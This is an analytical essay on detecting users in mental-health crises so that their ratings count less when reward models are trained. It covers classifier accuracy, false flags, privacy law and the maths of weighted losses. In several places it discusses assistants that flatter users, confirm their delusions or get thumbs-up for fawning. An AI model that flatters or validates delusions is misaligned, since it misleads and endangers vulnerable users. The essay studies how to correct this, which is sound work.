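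The share of users who show signs of psychosis or mania is seven times the share of messages that do. If these users send about as many messages as everyone else, roughly one in seven of their messages shows a sign. Moore and colleagues found a similar proportion in a very different group. Every participant's log contained evidence of delusional thinking, but on average 15.5% of a participant's messages expressed a delusion. A detector that flags single messages would therefore miss most ratings from people in these states, including one given right after a short "yes, exactly".

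Flagging the whole account would discount too much, including a user's feedback on a spreadsheet question along with their feedback on a conversation about a cosmic mission. The psychological state people express varies more within one person than between people. Flagging accounts would also require the company to keep a running record of each user's apparent mental health, which may legally count as health data even though the company only inferred it. Still, account histories would help most with states that are hard to detect in a single conversation. A manic episode lasts for days or weeks, and a series of increasingly ambitious messages sent at four in the morning is stronger evidence of one than any single message.

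The conversation is a reasonable compromise, but conversations vary widely in length. In the logs from Moore and colleagues, the median conversation had 14 messages and the longest had 5,067. A detector that checks every message and flags the conversation after a single hit is more likely to wrongly flag a harmless conversation the longer it runs. If it wrongly flags one harmless message in 1,000 and its errors are independent, it will wrongly flag about 2% of harmless conversations with 20 messages and 18% of those with 200. Sharma and colleagues reduce this problem by telling the classifier to consider how often the signs occur. Under their instructions, one sign every five to ten messages suggests a clear pattern, while one every twenty or more usually does not.

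The natural unit to check when discounting feedback is the conversation up to the rated reply, with most attention to the messages just before it. A crisis that begins forty messages after a thumbs-up is little reason to discount that thumbs-up.

### How a detector turns text into a flag

Suppose a user spends sixty messages developing a new theory of gravity, says they haven't slept since Tuesday, and gives a thumbs-up when the assistant compares them to Einstein. A detector like the one Sharma and colleagues used would process this conversation in three steps.

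The screening step uses a small, cheap model, Claude Haiku 4.5, to discard conversations that seem irrelevant. It kept 110,233 of about 1.5 million ordinary conversations (7.35%), leaving far fewer for the expensive model to process. The physics conversation might be discarded here, because the screen removes purely technical work and the user's one remark about sleep is easy to overlook.

To test the screen, the researchers ran it and the full classifier on 5,000 rated conversations. The screen discarded 9% of the conversations in which the classifier found moderate or severe vulnerability, attachment, reliance or deference to the AI's authority. The figure rose to 12% when disempowerment potential was counted too. These figures compare one model with another, so they leave out any case that both would miss. The screen's misses also add to the classifier's. If the classifier alone would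 find 90% of the true cases, and the screen passes 91% of those, the whole system finds about 82%.

Existing moderation tools, which developers built to catch hate, violence and sexual content, can't stand in for a detector of mental states without separate testing. *AI Content Moderation in Therapy Conversations* (Kim, Wang and colleagues, 2026) compared tools from OpenAI, Google and Meta with human labels on 258 counseling transcripts. For harmful or inappropriate replies by the counselor, recall was 9% for OpenAI's tool, 3% for Google's and 34% for Meta's. Meta's tool flagged the most, but about 90% of its flags were for "specialized advice", which counselors give all the time. The study tested the tools on counselors' replies, not clients' distress, so these figures don't directly measure how well the tools would detect distress.

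A larger model, Claude Opus 4.5, grades each remaining conversation against a rubric that contains a definition, four levels of severity, examples and a list of things that don't count. Under its instructions, the model must rely on what the user explicitly writes or describes, and must not infer a problem from enthusiasm, politeness, heavy use or a sensitive topic. This protects many ordinary users from being wrongly flagged, but the model may miss some cases of mania because enthusiasm is one of the few outward signs of it.

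Moore and colleagues used a different model, Gemini 3 Flash, and a smaller unit of text. The model read one message and the three before it, then returned a short explanation, the words that supported its decision, and a score from 0 to 10. A human reviewer could use the quoted words to see quickly why the model had flagged something.

The company must then decide how strong the evidence has to be before flagging a conversation. Moore and colleagues required a score of 7 for most labels and 9 for those about violence or self-harm, to reduce false flags. Sharma and colleagues usually combined the moderate and severe grades.

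*Response and Prompt Evaluation to Prevent Parasocial Relationships with Chatbots* (2025) shows how much the threshold can matter. A parasocial relationship is a one-sided attachment, here to a chatbot. The researchers had Claude write 30 dialogues: ten in which the user formed one, ten in which the chatbot was merely sycophantic, and ten with neither. A Claude model then voted five times at each turn on whether the relationship was parasocial.

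| Votes needed to flag | Parasocial dialogues flagged | Merely sycophantic dialogues flagged | Neutral dialogues flagged |
|---|---|---|---|
| All five | 10 of 10 | 0 of 10 | 0 of 10 |
| At least three | 10 of 10 | 6 of 10 | 0 of 10 |
| Any one | 10 of 10 | 9 of 10 | 3 of 10 |

At the looser thresholds, the detector misclassified the chatbot's flattery as the user's attachment. If it were used to filter reward data, this error would remove ratings because of what the assistant did, regardless of the user's state. Removing a thumbs-up for flattery would be welcome, but the filter would also remove the thumbs-down from users who told the assistant to stop fawning.

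The perfect score under the unanimous rule is weaker evidence than it looks. With no false flags in 20 dialogues, the true false-flag rate could be as high as 14% at the 95% confidence level. Claude also wrote the dialogues it judged, and invented attachment is probably more obvious than real attachment. In one dialogue, the detector needed only the opening message, in which the user called the chatbot "the only source I trust now".

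### What the accuracy tests measured

Sharma and colleagues lead with the finding that over 95% of Claude Opus 4.5's grades were within one level of a human's. This comes from a small test in which one person graded 50 English conversations on seven scales, giving 350 comparisons. Claude's grade matched the human's exactly in 74% of them. Agreement was highest for attachment, reliance and deference to the AI's authority.

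A filter has to make a yes-or-no decision, so being within one level is not enough. If a company flags conversations from "moderate" upward, the difference between mild and moderate decides whether a rating counts. A classifier that always answered "mild" would be within one level on every none, mild and moderate case but would never flag anything. The researchers also selected conversations to include more severe cases than usual, so the test was more informative about those cases but could not show how often the classifier would wrongly flag ordinary conversations. They caution that their method does not give high-precision estimates.

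Moore and colleagues studied 391,562 messages from 19 users, many of whom came from a support group for people harmed by chatbots and some from cases that journalists had investigated. They developed 28 labels, such as "user expresses isolation" and "chatbot claims to be sentient". To check the model that applied the labels, they took 20 messages for each label, ten that the model had marked and ten chosen at random. Three people judged each message without seeing the model's answer.

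Kappa is a measure of agreement that is 0 when raters agree only as often as chance would predict and 1 when they always agree. The model's kappa was 0.566 against the majority of the human judges, and the humans' kappa among themselves was 0.613. The model agreed with people almost as well as they agreed with each other, but people did not agree very well. These figures are averages, and agreement varied widely between labels.

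| What the user expressed | Model against human majority | Humans among themselves |
|---|---|---|
| Isolation | 0.90 | 0.93 |
| Suicidal thoughts | 0.80 | 0.86 |
| Romantic interest in the chatbot | 0.60 | 0.40 |
| A delusion | 0.40 | 0.53 |
| Friendship with the chatbot | 0.36 | 0.51 |

Each row is based on only 20 messages, but the pattern is plausible. People who feel alone or want to die often say so in recognizable words. To identify a delusion, a reader has to decide whether the claim is implausible and whether the user means it, and trained people disagree about both. On this evidence, detectors work best for open distress and much less well for the delusional beliefs that matter most to the discounting proposal. None of the 28 labels covers mania itself.

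For the randomly chosen messages, the results were worse than the overall kappa suggests. Human judges found the label present in 25 of 280 cases, and the model caught 19 of them, a recall of 76%. It also marked 30 messages that the humans did not, so its precision was 39%. These logs were full of delusional talk. Where real cases are rarer, precision falls unless the false-positive rate (the share of harmless cases that the detector flags) falls too.

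Because the subject is sensitive, two of the researchers also read every message that the model had marked as expressing suicidal or violent thoughts. They confirmed 69 of the 81 messages marked as suicidal (85%) and 82 of the 133 marked as violent (62%). In the small sample, 80% of the marked messages had been confirmed for each label, so the sample overstated the accuracy of the violent label by 18 percentage points.

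Moore and colleagues recommend their tool only for broad statistics or as a first pass before people read the messages, and they don't claim that their labels can separate delusional conversations from others. This is more compatible with holding flagged ratings for review than with deleting them automatically.

Clinical expertise would help but wouldn't remove the disagreement. When OpenAI asked psychiatrists and psychologists whether replies in serious mental health conversations were desirable, any two agreed 71–77% of the time. They were judging replies rather than users' states, but judging a stranger's state from text may be no easier.

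### Why most flags may be false

OpenAI acknowledges that its systems have to accept some false positives to achieve useful recall, and compares the problem to screening for a rare disease. When a condition affects one person in 10,000, even a very accurate test can flag more healthy people than sick ones. The share of flags that are correct depends on the base rate:

precision = (base rate × recall) / (base rate × recall + (1 − base rate) × false-positive rate)

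Suppose a company runs a detector on a million rated conversations. The detector finds 90% of the real cases and wrongly flags 1% of the rest. The table applies these assumed rates to several published prevalence figures.

| Condition and source of the base rate | Base rate | Correct flags | False flags | Precision |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Moderate vulnerability, rated Claude conversations | about 4% | 36,000 | 9,600 | 79% |
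| Severe vulnerability, ordinary Claude conversations | 1 in 300 | 3,000 | 9,970 | 23% |
| Psychosis or mania, weekly ChatGPT users | 0.07% | 630 | 9,990 | 6% |
| Psychosis or mania, ChatGPT messages | 0.01% | 90 | 10,000 | 1% |

The same detector is right four times out of five when it looks for moderate vulnerability and almost always wrong when it looks for messages that show mania. A company that wants to remove as few good ratings as possible might therefore prefer a broad category. But a broad category also includes many people, like the parent of the child with leukemia, whose distress is weak evidence about their judgment of a reply.

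A filter needs the base rate among rated conversations, which none of these figures measures directly. OpenAI reports shares of weekly users or of messages. The 1 in 300 figure comes from ordinary Claude traffic, and rated conversations seem more personal. The screen that kept 7.35% of ordinary conversations kept 21.6% of the rated sample, although the two samples come from different periods. If personal conversations make up more of the rated data, severe cases probably do too, and precision would be higher than the table shows.

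The assumed 1% error rate may also be too high or too low. Sharma and colleagues' system graded only about 1 in 300 conversations as severely vulnerable, including any it graded wrongly. Its false-positive rate must therefore be below about 0.33%, which is lower than the table assumes. But any mistaken grades would also lower the estimate of the true base rate. If half were wrong and recall was 90%, only about 1 conversation in 540 would really be severe. By contrast, the model that Moore and colleagues tested wrongly flagged 11.8% of the random messages that human judges considered negative. That rate would produce about 118,000 false flags in a million conversations, though ordinary conversations should contain fewer borderline cases than Moore and colleagues' logs did.

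To reach 90% precision with the same recall, a detector could wrongly flag at most about 1 in 3,000 harmless conversations if the base rate is 1 in 300, or 1 in 14,000 if it is 0.07%. Proving that a detector is this accurate takes much larger tests than anyone has described. To be 95% confident that the false-flag rate is below 1 in 3,000, a company would need to check about 9,000 harmless conversations and find no false flags, while Sharma and colleagues' human labels covered 50 conversations.

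A second check on each flagged conversation helps a great deal if it makes different mistakes from the first. Suppose it confirms 90% of the real cases and rejects 90% of the false ones. At a base rate of 1 in 300, it would leave about 2,700 correct flags and 1,000 false ones, raising precision from 23% to 73%. Asking the same model again is less useful. In the test with 30 dialogues, at least three of the five votes were wrong at some point in six of the ten sycophantic conversations, which suggests the model misread them in the same way each time.

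Low precision is less serious for reward data, though, than for a system that calls an ambulance. In the example with severe vulnerability, the company would drop about 13,000 ratings out of a million, or 1.3%, most of them by mistake. If the mistakes were spread evenly, a reward model trained on the remaining ratings would hardly differ from one trained on all of them.

The detector's false positives probably would not be spread evenly. Suppose 20,000 of the million conversations involve dark fiction, and the detector wrongly flags 25% of them but only 0.5% of the rest. The overall false-positive rate would still be about 1%, so a company that looked only at that rate would miss the problem. People who write dark fiction would lose 25% of their ratings, most likely those for the most intense scenes, and the reward model would learn what makes a good scene mainly from milder stories.

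### Who the detector is likely to flag by mistake

Neither Sharma and colleagues nor Moore and colleagues report error rates for particular groups of users. Their rubrics and examples show where errors are likely, but not how common they are.

Fiction is the best-documented source of detection errors. One group of conversations that Sharma and colleagues' system classified as moderately vulnerable consisted of long role-plays about characters who were suicidal, abused or hurting themselves. The users mostly kept control of the story, and only two briefly disclosed their own distress or said they were using the story to work through trauma. The rubrics for reality distortion and reliance exclude role-play, but the one for vulnerability does not. Adding the exclusion would be easy, but it would cause other errors. Moore and colleagues needed many rounds of revision to make their model distinguish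 role-play from sincere statements. One of their participants began by writing fiction with a chatbot and came to believe that it was a sentient version of a character.

Classifiers may also mistake sincere religious belief for a distortion of reality. Sharma and colleagues tell the classifier that people can use tarot, astrology or religious guidance for reflection without any such distortion. The concern arises when the assistant presents these frameworks as literal truth, especially if they override evidence in an important decision. This distinction protects someone who finds a tarot reading thought-provoking better than someone who sincerely believes that God answers prayers. The rubric's examples of severe distortion include a user who receives life instructions from their dead mother, with the assistant confirming that her spirit is watching. The instructions extend to money, which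 is a good reason for concern. But many bereaved people speak of the dead as present, and a classifier could easily give the example too much weight.

Grief also raises the vulnerability grade even when the classifier makes no mistake. Its instructions allow it to infer distress from events, such as a relative's serious illness, even if the user expresses none. Under the same instructions, it usually raises the grade one level for anyone under 18, so a teenager with ordinary worries counts as mildly vulnerable and one with a family crisis as moderately vulnerable. A filter set at "moderate" would then drop teenagers' ratings more often than adults' in the same circumstances. That may be right for a safety measure, but nobody has shown that these teenagers' ratings are less reliable.

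The evidence on language and dialect is thinner. Sharma and colleagues instructed the classifier not to treat typos, abbreviations or fragmented sentences as signs of distress, since many people, especially younger ones, write this way in chats. They did not report whether the instruction worked. They validated the classifier only on English conversations, then applied it to a random sample of consumer traffic. Moore and colleagues excluded eight logs in languages other than English. People express despair, devotion and affection very differently across languages, so a classifier that is accurate in English may not be accurate in other languages.

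The test question about dependency could wrongly flag neurodivergent users. One group of severe cases included users who consulted the assistant before almost every action and made statements such as "my brain cannot hold structure alone". Some people with ADHD or autism might say the same about a planner or a support worker. They would fit the description of dependency because they would struggle without the aid, even if it lets them live more independently. Sharma and colleagues did not record users' diagnoses, so nobody can tell how many of the flagged users were in this position.

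The classifier may also wrongly flag people who have information it lacks. Its instructions for reality distortion are to use its best judgment of current scientific consensus, without researching each claim in detail. A model's training data ends at some date, so a user who discusses a real discovery made after that date may look deluded.

Missed cases can cluster in the same way. Moore and colleagues point out that people may use many euphemisms for suicide, and someone who knows the system flags certain words may avoid them. A detector is also less likely to flag a manic user who writes fluent, technical prose than one whose sentences are incoherent. The filter would then keep the misleading ratings of articulate users and drop those of others in the same state.

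A company can roughly gauge these problems by comparing how often the detector flags conversations across topics and languages. An unusually high rate in fantasy writing or in Portuguese could mean that the detector is making mistakes there, or that more of those users are in crisis. To find out which, people would have to read a sample of the conversations, including many that users never expected anyone else to see.

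## The privacy cost of inferring a user's mental state

AI companies already process whatever users type, including what they write about their health. To discount a rating, they also have to infer that the person who gave it was probably manic, delusional, distressed or dependent on the assistant, and few of these people asked anyone to assess them.

Rating one reply also exposes the rest of the conversation, because Anthropic keeps rated conversations longer than others, though anonymously. Someone who spends a night writing about their marriage and gives one answer a thumbs-up therefore shares everything they wrote in that conversation. A discounting system would run a mental health detector on these stored conversations. Removing the account name gives only limited protection, because someone in crisis may well mention a partner, an employer, a town or a medication.

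### Scanning, storing and reusing

When a company scans a conversation for signs of a mental state, the privacy risks depend a good deal on whether it stores the result and whether it uses the result for anything except training.

Scanning uses software to process text the company already holds. If the result is deleted at once and nobody sees it, the user suffers little practical harm. Many people would still object to being assessed by software for their mental state, and some might write less openly if they knew about it.

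Storing an inference about a user's mental state creates a new record. If a long conversation about gravity is flagged "possible mania", an employee can look up the flag, a hacker can steal it and a court can demand it. The flags also make vulnerable people easier to find, because anyone with access can sort by them in seconds instead of searching a million transcripts. The record also includes the detector's mistakes, which may outnumber its correct flags when the condition is rare.

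Reusing inferences about a user's mental state outside training can do the most harm, because other people may then intervene in the user's life. OpenAI has described several such uses of crisis detection. In *Helping people when they need it most* (2025), OpenAI wrote that it sends the conversations of users who are planning to harm others to a small team of reviewers, who can ban accounts and may refer imminent threats of serious physical harm to the police. It was "currently" not referring self-harm cases to the police, out of respect for users' privacy. In *An update on our mental health-related work* (2026), OpenAI wrote that parents receive safety notifications about their teenagers' use of ChatGPT, and that adults would soon be able to name a trusted contact to be notified when the user may need support.

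Neither post mentions user ratings. But a company can change its policy on self-harm or add new kinds of alert, and it would still have any flags it had stored for training. It could also use those flags for advertising. People in manic episodes sometimes spend recklessly, so a list of them would be valuable to lenders and online betting companies.

A less hypothetical concern is that stored flags could be used in court. OpenAI's 2026 update reports that a California court had coordinated several mental health cases involving ChatGPT into a single proceeding, and acknowledges that such cases involve private information. A plaintiff in such a case might want a stored flag as evidence that the company had recognized the user's mania. In a custody dispute, the other parent might want the same flag as evidence against the user. A company that never stored the flag can't hand it over, which protects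 the user but also protects the company from evidence against it.

### Inferred health data in EU law

Article 9(1) of the European Union's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) prohibits companies from processing data concerning health unless an exception applies. Article 4(15) defines such data as personal data related to someone's physical or mental health that reveal information about their health status. Two rulings by the Court of Justice of the European Union (CJEU) make it difficult for a company to argue that a detector's flag falls outside this definition because it is only a deduction from what somebody typed.

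*Case C-184/20 Vyriausioji tarnybinės etikos komisija* (2022) concerned a Lithuanian law that required heads of publicly funded bodies to declare their private interests. An ethics commission published the declarations online, including the names of spouses and partners, from which a reader could deduce someone's sexual orientation. The court held that publishing data from which people can deduce sensitive facts counts as processing sensitive data.

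The court rejected the idea that Article 9 requires health data to have a more direct link to the subject than data about political opinions or religious beliefs. The wording could suggest this, because the article refers to data "revealing" those opinions or beliefs but data "concerning" health. The court rejected the distinction partly because the GDPR's own definition of health data uses the word "reveal".

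*Judgment of the Court in Case C-21/23* (2024) summarizes a CJEU ruling on health data in a dispute between two German pharmacists, one of whom sold non-prescription medicines through Amazon. The court held that a customer's name, address and order were health data, because they allow someone to deduce the customer's state of health. This applied even though the inference was only probable, since the customer might have bought the medicine for somebody else. The seller had to ask for explicit consent.

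By this reasoning, a company could not defend its flags by pointing out that many of them are wrong. If a probable link between a person and a packet of pills is health data, a probable link between a person and mania very likely is too. The detector's purpose also counts against the company, because it exists to infer users' mental states, whereas the pharmacist learned about customers' health in the course of selling medicine. The company's strongest argument for treating its flags differently is that both cases involved named people.

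If Article 9 applies, the company needs one of its exceptions, such as explicit consent. The exceptions do not include "legitimate interest", a common legal basis for handling ordinary personal data. Another exception covers protecting a person's vital interests when that person cannot consent. It might justify an emergency response to a suicidal user, but would hardly justify changing how much weight their feedback gets in training.

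The pharmacy ruling also allows EU member states to let companies sue competitors for breaching data protection law, on the ground that the breach is an unfair commercial practice. In a country with such a rule, one AI company could sue another over its mental health flags.

### The pending EU amendments

The EU is negotiating changes to the GDPR as part of the Digital Omnibus, a package the European Commission proposed in November 2025. One proposed article would state that companies may process personal data to develop and operate AI on the basis of legitimate interest. In April 2026, Agence Europe's *EU Council definitively closes door to use of personal data by AI* reported that a compromise text explicitly opposed the article. The member states have since changed their minds, and on October 21 they agreed on a negotiating position that includes a version of the article, according to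 the Council of the EU's *Digital rulebook* (2026).

Under the Council's version, companies would not need consent to process personal data on this basis, according to KIberblick's *Daten-Omnibus* (2026). Rudl's *Mehr KI-Training, weniger Datenschutz* (2026) reports that people would keep the right to object. The privacy campaign group noyb complains in *AI* (2026) that this right and the article's other safeguard already apply to any processing, so the article adds no real protection.

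As of December 2026, none of this is law, and the existing GDPR still applies. The European Parliament expects to settle its position in February 2027, and negotiations between the institutions will follow.

Even if the article passes, it would not by itself permit mental health flags, because it gives a legal basis for processing personal data in general but does not lift Article 9's separate ban on processing sensitive data. The Commission's final proposal left the definition of sensitive data unchanged (Brandstätter, 2025, *Simplifying of EU privacy rules leaves sensitive data definition untouched*). The Council's position includes safeguards meant to allow the use of sensitive data in training AI models (White, *EU member states finalize negotiating stance on Digital Omnibus*). A company would therefore have to rely on a new exception to Article 9.

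That exception seems a poor fit for a detector's flags, because the company creates them on purpose. ztfr.eu's *The Digital Omnibus and AI* describes the exception as covering sensitive data "you never wanted but cannot fully avoid". The slides *Unpacking the EU Digital Simplification Omnibus* call such processing "incidental or residual" and record a request to clarify its scope. A user's remark about their medication, among a million rated conversations, matches this description.

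Under the amendments, a company that trains on crisis conversations without checking them might therefore have an easier legal position than one that looks for them in order to limit the damage. Excluding these conversations might avoid the problem, since a company could present it as removing sensitive data it never wanted. Down-weighting is harder to present that way, because the company identifies the sensitive conversation and then keeps using it.

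Article 4a of the AI Act, a separate provision in the package, covers the deliberate use of sensitive data to detect and correct bias in AI systems. A company might argue that discounting ratings from manic users corrects a bias in the reward model. That argument is valid in the statistical sense of "bias", but a regulator may read the word as unfair treatment of groups of people.

### Washington State's law on inferred health data

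The United States has no general equivalent of the GDPR, and the federal health privacy law, HIPAA, covers health data only when certain organizations, such as health care providers, collect it. Washington State passed the *Washington My Health My Data Act* (2023) to cover companies that HIPAA does not. The act addresses inference more directly than the GDPR does.

The act protects information that is linked or reasonably linkable to a consumer and identifies the person's past, present or future physical or mental health status. This includes health information that a company derives from nonhealth information by algorithms or machine learning and associates with the person. The act defines "collect" to include "infer" and "derive", so a company that deduces mania from a conversation about physics has collected health data even if the user never mentioned health.

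The company may infer a user's mental state only with consent for a specified purpose, or as far as necessary to provide a product or service that the user requested. Someone who asks a chatbot for help with a business plan has not requested a better reward model, so the company would probably need consent. Accepting general terms of use does not count as consent. The request for consent must also state how the company will use the data and how the user can withdraw consent.

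The act exempts research only if it is public or peer-reviewed, in the public interest, and supervised by an ethics board or similar body. A published study of how distressed users rate replies might qualify, but routine training of a commercial assistant would not. The act also doesn't cover data that nobody can reasonably link to a person, if the company takes reasonable measures to prevent the data from being linked to anyone, publicly commits not to reidentify them, and binds any recipients to the same terms.

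### What is unsettled for a short-lived flag

Neither CJEU ruling dealt with anything like a company removing the account name from a rated conversation, running the detector, using the result once to set a training weight and deleting it a second later.

Deleting the flag quickly reduces the harm it can do but probably doesn't help much legally, because the law still applies while the flag exists. The GDPR's definition of processing covers any operation on personal data, including use and erasure, and the Washington act similarly covers "any operation or set of operations".

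It is less clear whether the conversation still concerns an identifiable person. A request to fix a formula identifies nobody, but a user who describes being the only vet in a small town, with a husband who has just moved out, may be easy to find. A company would have to judge this across millions of conversations, and those that show a crisis are likely to contain the most personal detail.

Flags for mania and psychosis clearly concern health, but other flags are harder to classify. Grief is not an illness, and emotional reliance on a chatbot is not an established diagnosis, so a company could argue that flags for distress or dependency only describe behavior. Under the CJEU's approach, whether a flag concerns health depends on what someone could deduce from it. A single category that includes both suicidal users and people who use the chatbot too much would be hard to defend as nonmedical.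 Renaming it "low-reliability rating" would not help if staff knew what it meant.

### Keeping only the weight, or nothing

The simplest safeguard is to run the detector in memory, convert its output to a weight and store only the weight. But if the company lowers weights only for flagged conversations, anyone who sees a weight of 0.2 next to a conversation can tell that it was flagged.

The company could hide the flags by also lowering the weights of other ratings at random. Suppose the detector flags 1.3% of ratings, and the company gives the same low weight to 10% of the rest. Only about 12% of the low-weight ratings would then be flagged ones. However, the reward data would lose about 8% of its total weight from ratings with nothing wrong with them.

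Excluding flagged conversations leaves less of a record of users' inferred mental states than down-weighting their ratings. Once the company deletes a flagged conversation and its rating, the remaining data contain no marks, and only someone with a copy of the original list could work out what is missing. A down-weighted rating stays marked for as long as it is in the data. Holding ratings for human review may be the most accurate option, but it is also the most intrusive because a stranger reads the conversation.

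The company could also discard the weight after each use and run the detector again whenever it trains. This takes more computing time and leaves no record for investigating mistakes. Keeping totals would partly solve that problem. The company could learn, for example, that it flagged 3% of conversations in Portuguese and 1% in English without knowing which ones, though it would still need to read some conversations to explain the difference.

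Deletion requests create a similar conflict. The Washington act gives people the right to have their health data deleted, including from archives and backups. But if the company has unlinked conversations from accounts, it may not be able to find the conversations of the person asking. Deleting a conversation also does not undo its effect on a reward model already trained on it.

### Aggregate analysis with Clio

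Anthropic's Clio lets researchers study conversations without reading them. A model describes each conversation, the software groups similar descriptions, and researchers see summaries of the groups. Sharma and colleagues used Clio to study disempowerment, and state that nobody viewed user data without permission. They analyzed only single transcripts because of privacy restrictions.

This kind of analysis can help a company decide whether discounting is worthwhile. The company could compare the thumbs-up rates of manic and other users, and publish the totals, without storing a flag on any user. The analysis is not enough to carry out the discounting, which requires identifying the ratings to discount during training. The company could lower the weight of every rating in a group where approval seems misleading, such as conversations about cosmic missions, but that amounts to filtering by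 topic.

### Differential privacy

Differential privacy is a mathematical limit on how much the output of a calculation can depend on one person's data. A procedure M satisfies it if, for any two datasets D and D′ that differ only in one person's data, and any set of outcomes S:

P(M(D) ∈ S) ≤ e^ε × P(M(D′) ∈ S)

A small ε means the result would look almost the same without that person. Developers can apply this to training by capping each person's influence on the model and adding random noise. Outsiders who probe the reward model then learn little about any one user's ratings or how they were weighted. The cap would also limit the influence of a user who rates hundreds of replies during one manic episode, but not the combined influence of thousands of users who lean the same way. Neither measure protects the flags stored inside the company.

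To protect users' privacy, the software could reverse some flags at random before saving them, so that nobody could be sure any saved flag was real. The table shows the effect if the detector had flagged 13,000 of a million ratings.

| ε | Most that a saved flag can raise the odds of a real one | Ratings discounted | Share the detector had really flagged |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2.7 times | 275,000 | 3% |
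| 3 | 20 times | 59,200 | 21% |
| 5 | 148 times | 19,500 | 66% |

Strong protection would make the company discount more than a quarter of its ratings, nearly all of them for no reason. The filter works with weak protection, but a saved flag is then good evidence of the person's mental state. Someone who rates many conversations has even less protection if the company can link the flags to one account, because the random reversals average out.

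### Separate consent

Explicit consent is the clearest legal route in both the EU and Washington. A company could ask users in the settings, separately from its terms of use, whether it may check rated conversations for signs of a mental health crisis when it trains its models. Asking before any crisis would be better, since someone who is manic or paranoid may not be able to weigh the question.

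The company must then decide what to do with ratings from people who refuse. If it keeps them without scanning, the filter misses everyone in crisis who said no, and people who fear surveillance may be especially likely to refuse. If it drops them, it could lose most of its data. With a 30% consent rate, it would discard 700,000 of every million ratings to avoid training on a few thousand bad ones.

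### Excluding whole topics

A company could avoid inferring individual users' mental states by excluding every rating from conversations about health, or about personal matters generally. The software would then only have to recognize that a conversation is about depression, not whether the user is depressed, caring for a depressed parent or writing an essay.

A label such as "asks about lithium doses" is less intrusive than an inference about the user's mental state, but it may still count as health data under EU law. The CJEU treated an order for non-prescription medicine as health data even though the buyer might not be the patient, and the label allows a similar guess about the user's health. With such a label, the company can delete the conversation immediately and has no reason to infer anything more about the user.

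The loss of data could be large. Excluding every conversation that Sharma and colleagues' first screen kept would remove about 216,000 of every million ratings, compared with about 13,000 for the detector of severe vulnerability in the earlier example. A rule limited to health would remove fewer.

It would also miss many of the ratings that matter most. A manic user may be discussing physics, property investment or scripture, and a dependent user may be asking what to cook. Meanwhile, the company would lose ratings from people who found a clear explanation of their medication helpful, and would need paid annotators to replace that feedback.

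Another option is to grade the assistant's reply. Software could look for replies that endorse extraordinary claims or tell users to cut off their families, and discount any thumbs-up on them, whoever gave it. This requires much less inference about the user, although deciding that a reply confirms a delusion still implies something about the user's mental state.

### Whether crisis scanning justifies the new use

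Supporters of discounting can reply that companies already scan conversations for crises, so using the results in training exposes nobody further. This argument has some merit, because if a company has already flagged a conversation, an automated system can give the user's feedback less weight without revealing the flag to anyone new or changing what the user sees. Excluding the feedback altogether would even keep a vulnerable person's conversation out of the reward data.

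But existing scans may not produce the flags needed to discount feedback. OpenAI's 2025 post gives the example of a user who hasn't slept for two nights and enthusiastically says they are invincible and can drive around the clock. OpenAI acknowledged that ChatGPT might not recognize the danger, and planned to train it to ground the person in reality. A model can learn to do that without sending a separate label outside the conversation. To discount the user's ratings, a company would have to create that label and look for elation and dependency as well as immediate danger.

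Detecting distress to offer a helpline number may help the user who receives it, while detecting it to give that user's feedback less weight in training helps future users and the company. The Washington act requires a company to disclose any additional purpose and obtain affirmative consent before using health data for it, so permission to scan for emergencies would not extend to training.

European law also requires the processing to be necessary. In the Lithuanian case, the CJEU stressed that personal data must be limited to what is necessary for their purpose, and asked whether less intrusive measures would work just as well. To defend mental health flags, a company would have to explain why it could not grade replies instead, or give all thumbs data less weight. It could still ask users for permission, but some would refuse a scan that only improves the product, even if they would accept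 one that might save their life.

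## Choosing how much a flagged rating counts

After a detector flags a conversation, the company has to decide how much the user's rating should count. Deleting the rating and counting it at a tenth of its value can have very different effects, and in some reward models the reduced weight changes nothing.

### The weighted loss

A reward model learns by minimizing a loss, a number that measures how badly its scores fit the ratings. To discount some of the ratings, a developer multiplies their contributions to the loss by a weight. For comparisons under the Bradley–Terry model, the weighted loss is

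L = −Σ wᵢ log σ(r(xᵢ, preferred) − r(xᵢ, rejected))

Here xᵢ is the conversation in the i-th comparison and wᵢ is its weight. For single ratings, let tᵢ be 1 for a thumbs-up and 0 for a thumbs-down, and let p be the model's estimate of the probability of a thumbs-up. The loss is then

L = −Σ wᵢ [tᵢ log p(xᵢ, yᵢ) + (1 − tᵢ) log(1 − p(xᵢ, yᵢ))]

*WildReward* trains on four levels of user satisfaction. With only two levels, its loss reduces to this one with every weight equal to 1.

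A company can set the weights in several ways:

- Exclusion sets w = 0 for every flagged conversation.
- A graded weight falls as the detector becomes more confident. For example, w = 1 − c, where c is the estimated probability that the user is in crisis.
- A selective weight also depends on the reply or the rating. For example, a thumbs-up for a reply that confirms a delusion gets w = 0, and every other rating gets w = 1.

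### Why the weight can cancel out

Suppose n users rate the same reply in the same conversation, and a share q of them give it a thumbs-up. If the weight depends only on the conversation, all n ratings have the same w, and together they add this to the loss:

−w n [q log p + (1 − q) log(1 − p)]

The best estimate is the p at which the slope of this expression is zero:

w n [q/p − (1 − q)/(1 − p)] = 0

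The weight multiplies the whole bracket, so every positive w gives the same answer, p = q. The same is true of comparisons, where the best-fitting scores satisfy σ(r(A) − r(B)) = the share of users who preferred A. A weight of 0.1 therefore leaves the learned reward in that conversation unchanged. The ratings stop affecting the model's prediction only at w = 0, when the prediction depends entirely on what the model learned from other data.

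Making the weight depend on the reply as well does not change this, as long as a thumbs-up and a thumbs-down on that reply count equally. If a thumbs-up has weight v and a thumbs-down has weight 1, the answer does change:

p/(1 − p) = v × q/(1 − q)

The weight v multiplies the odds of approval.

A weight that depends only on the conversation therefore matters only where the reward model generalizes from other conversations. Real reward models always do this to some extent, because almost every conversation is unique. The effect of down-weighting depends on how much they generalize.

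### A worked example

Suppose a company has 100,000 ratings of validating replies, meaning replies that agree with a user's grand claim. Of the 1,000 ratings from flagged conversations, 80% are thumbs-up, compared with 40% of the other 99,000.

A reward model that is blind to context cannot tell the two groups apart and learns a single average. A model that sees context learns a separate figure for flagged conversations. A third model also sees context but shrinks its estimate for flagged conversations toward the 40% it finds elsewhere, with the force of 1,000 ratings:

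p = (w × 800 + 1,000 × 0.4) / (w × 1,000 + 1,000)

The table shows the approval rate that each model would predict for a validating reply in a flagged conversation.

| Treatment of flagged ratings | Blind to context | Sees context | Sees context and shrinks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full weight | 40.4% | 80% | 60% |
| Weight 0.1 | 40.04% | 80% | 43.6% |
| Exclusion | 40% | No ratings to learn from | 40% |
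| Dropping only the thumbs-up | 39.9% | 0% | 33.3% |

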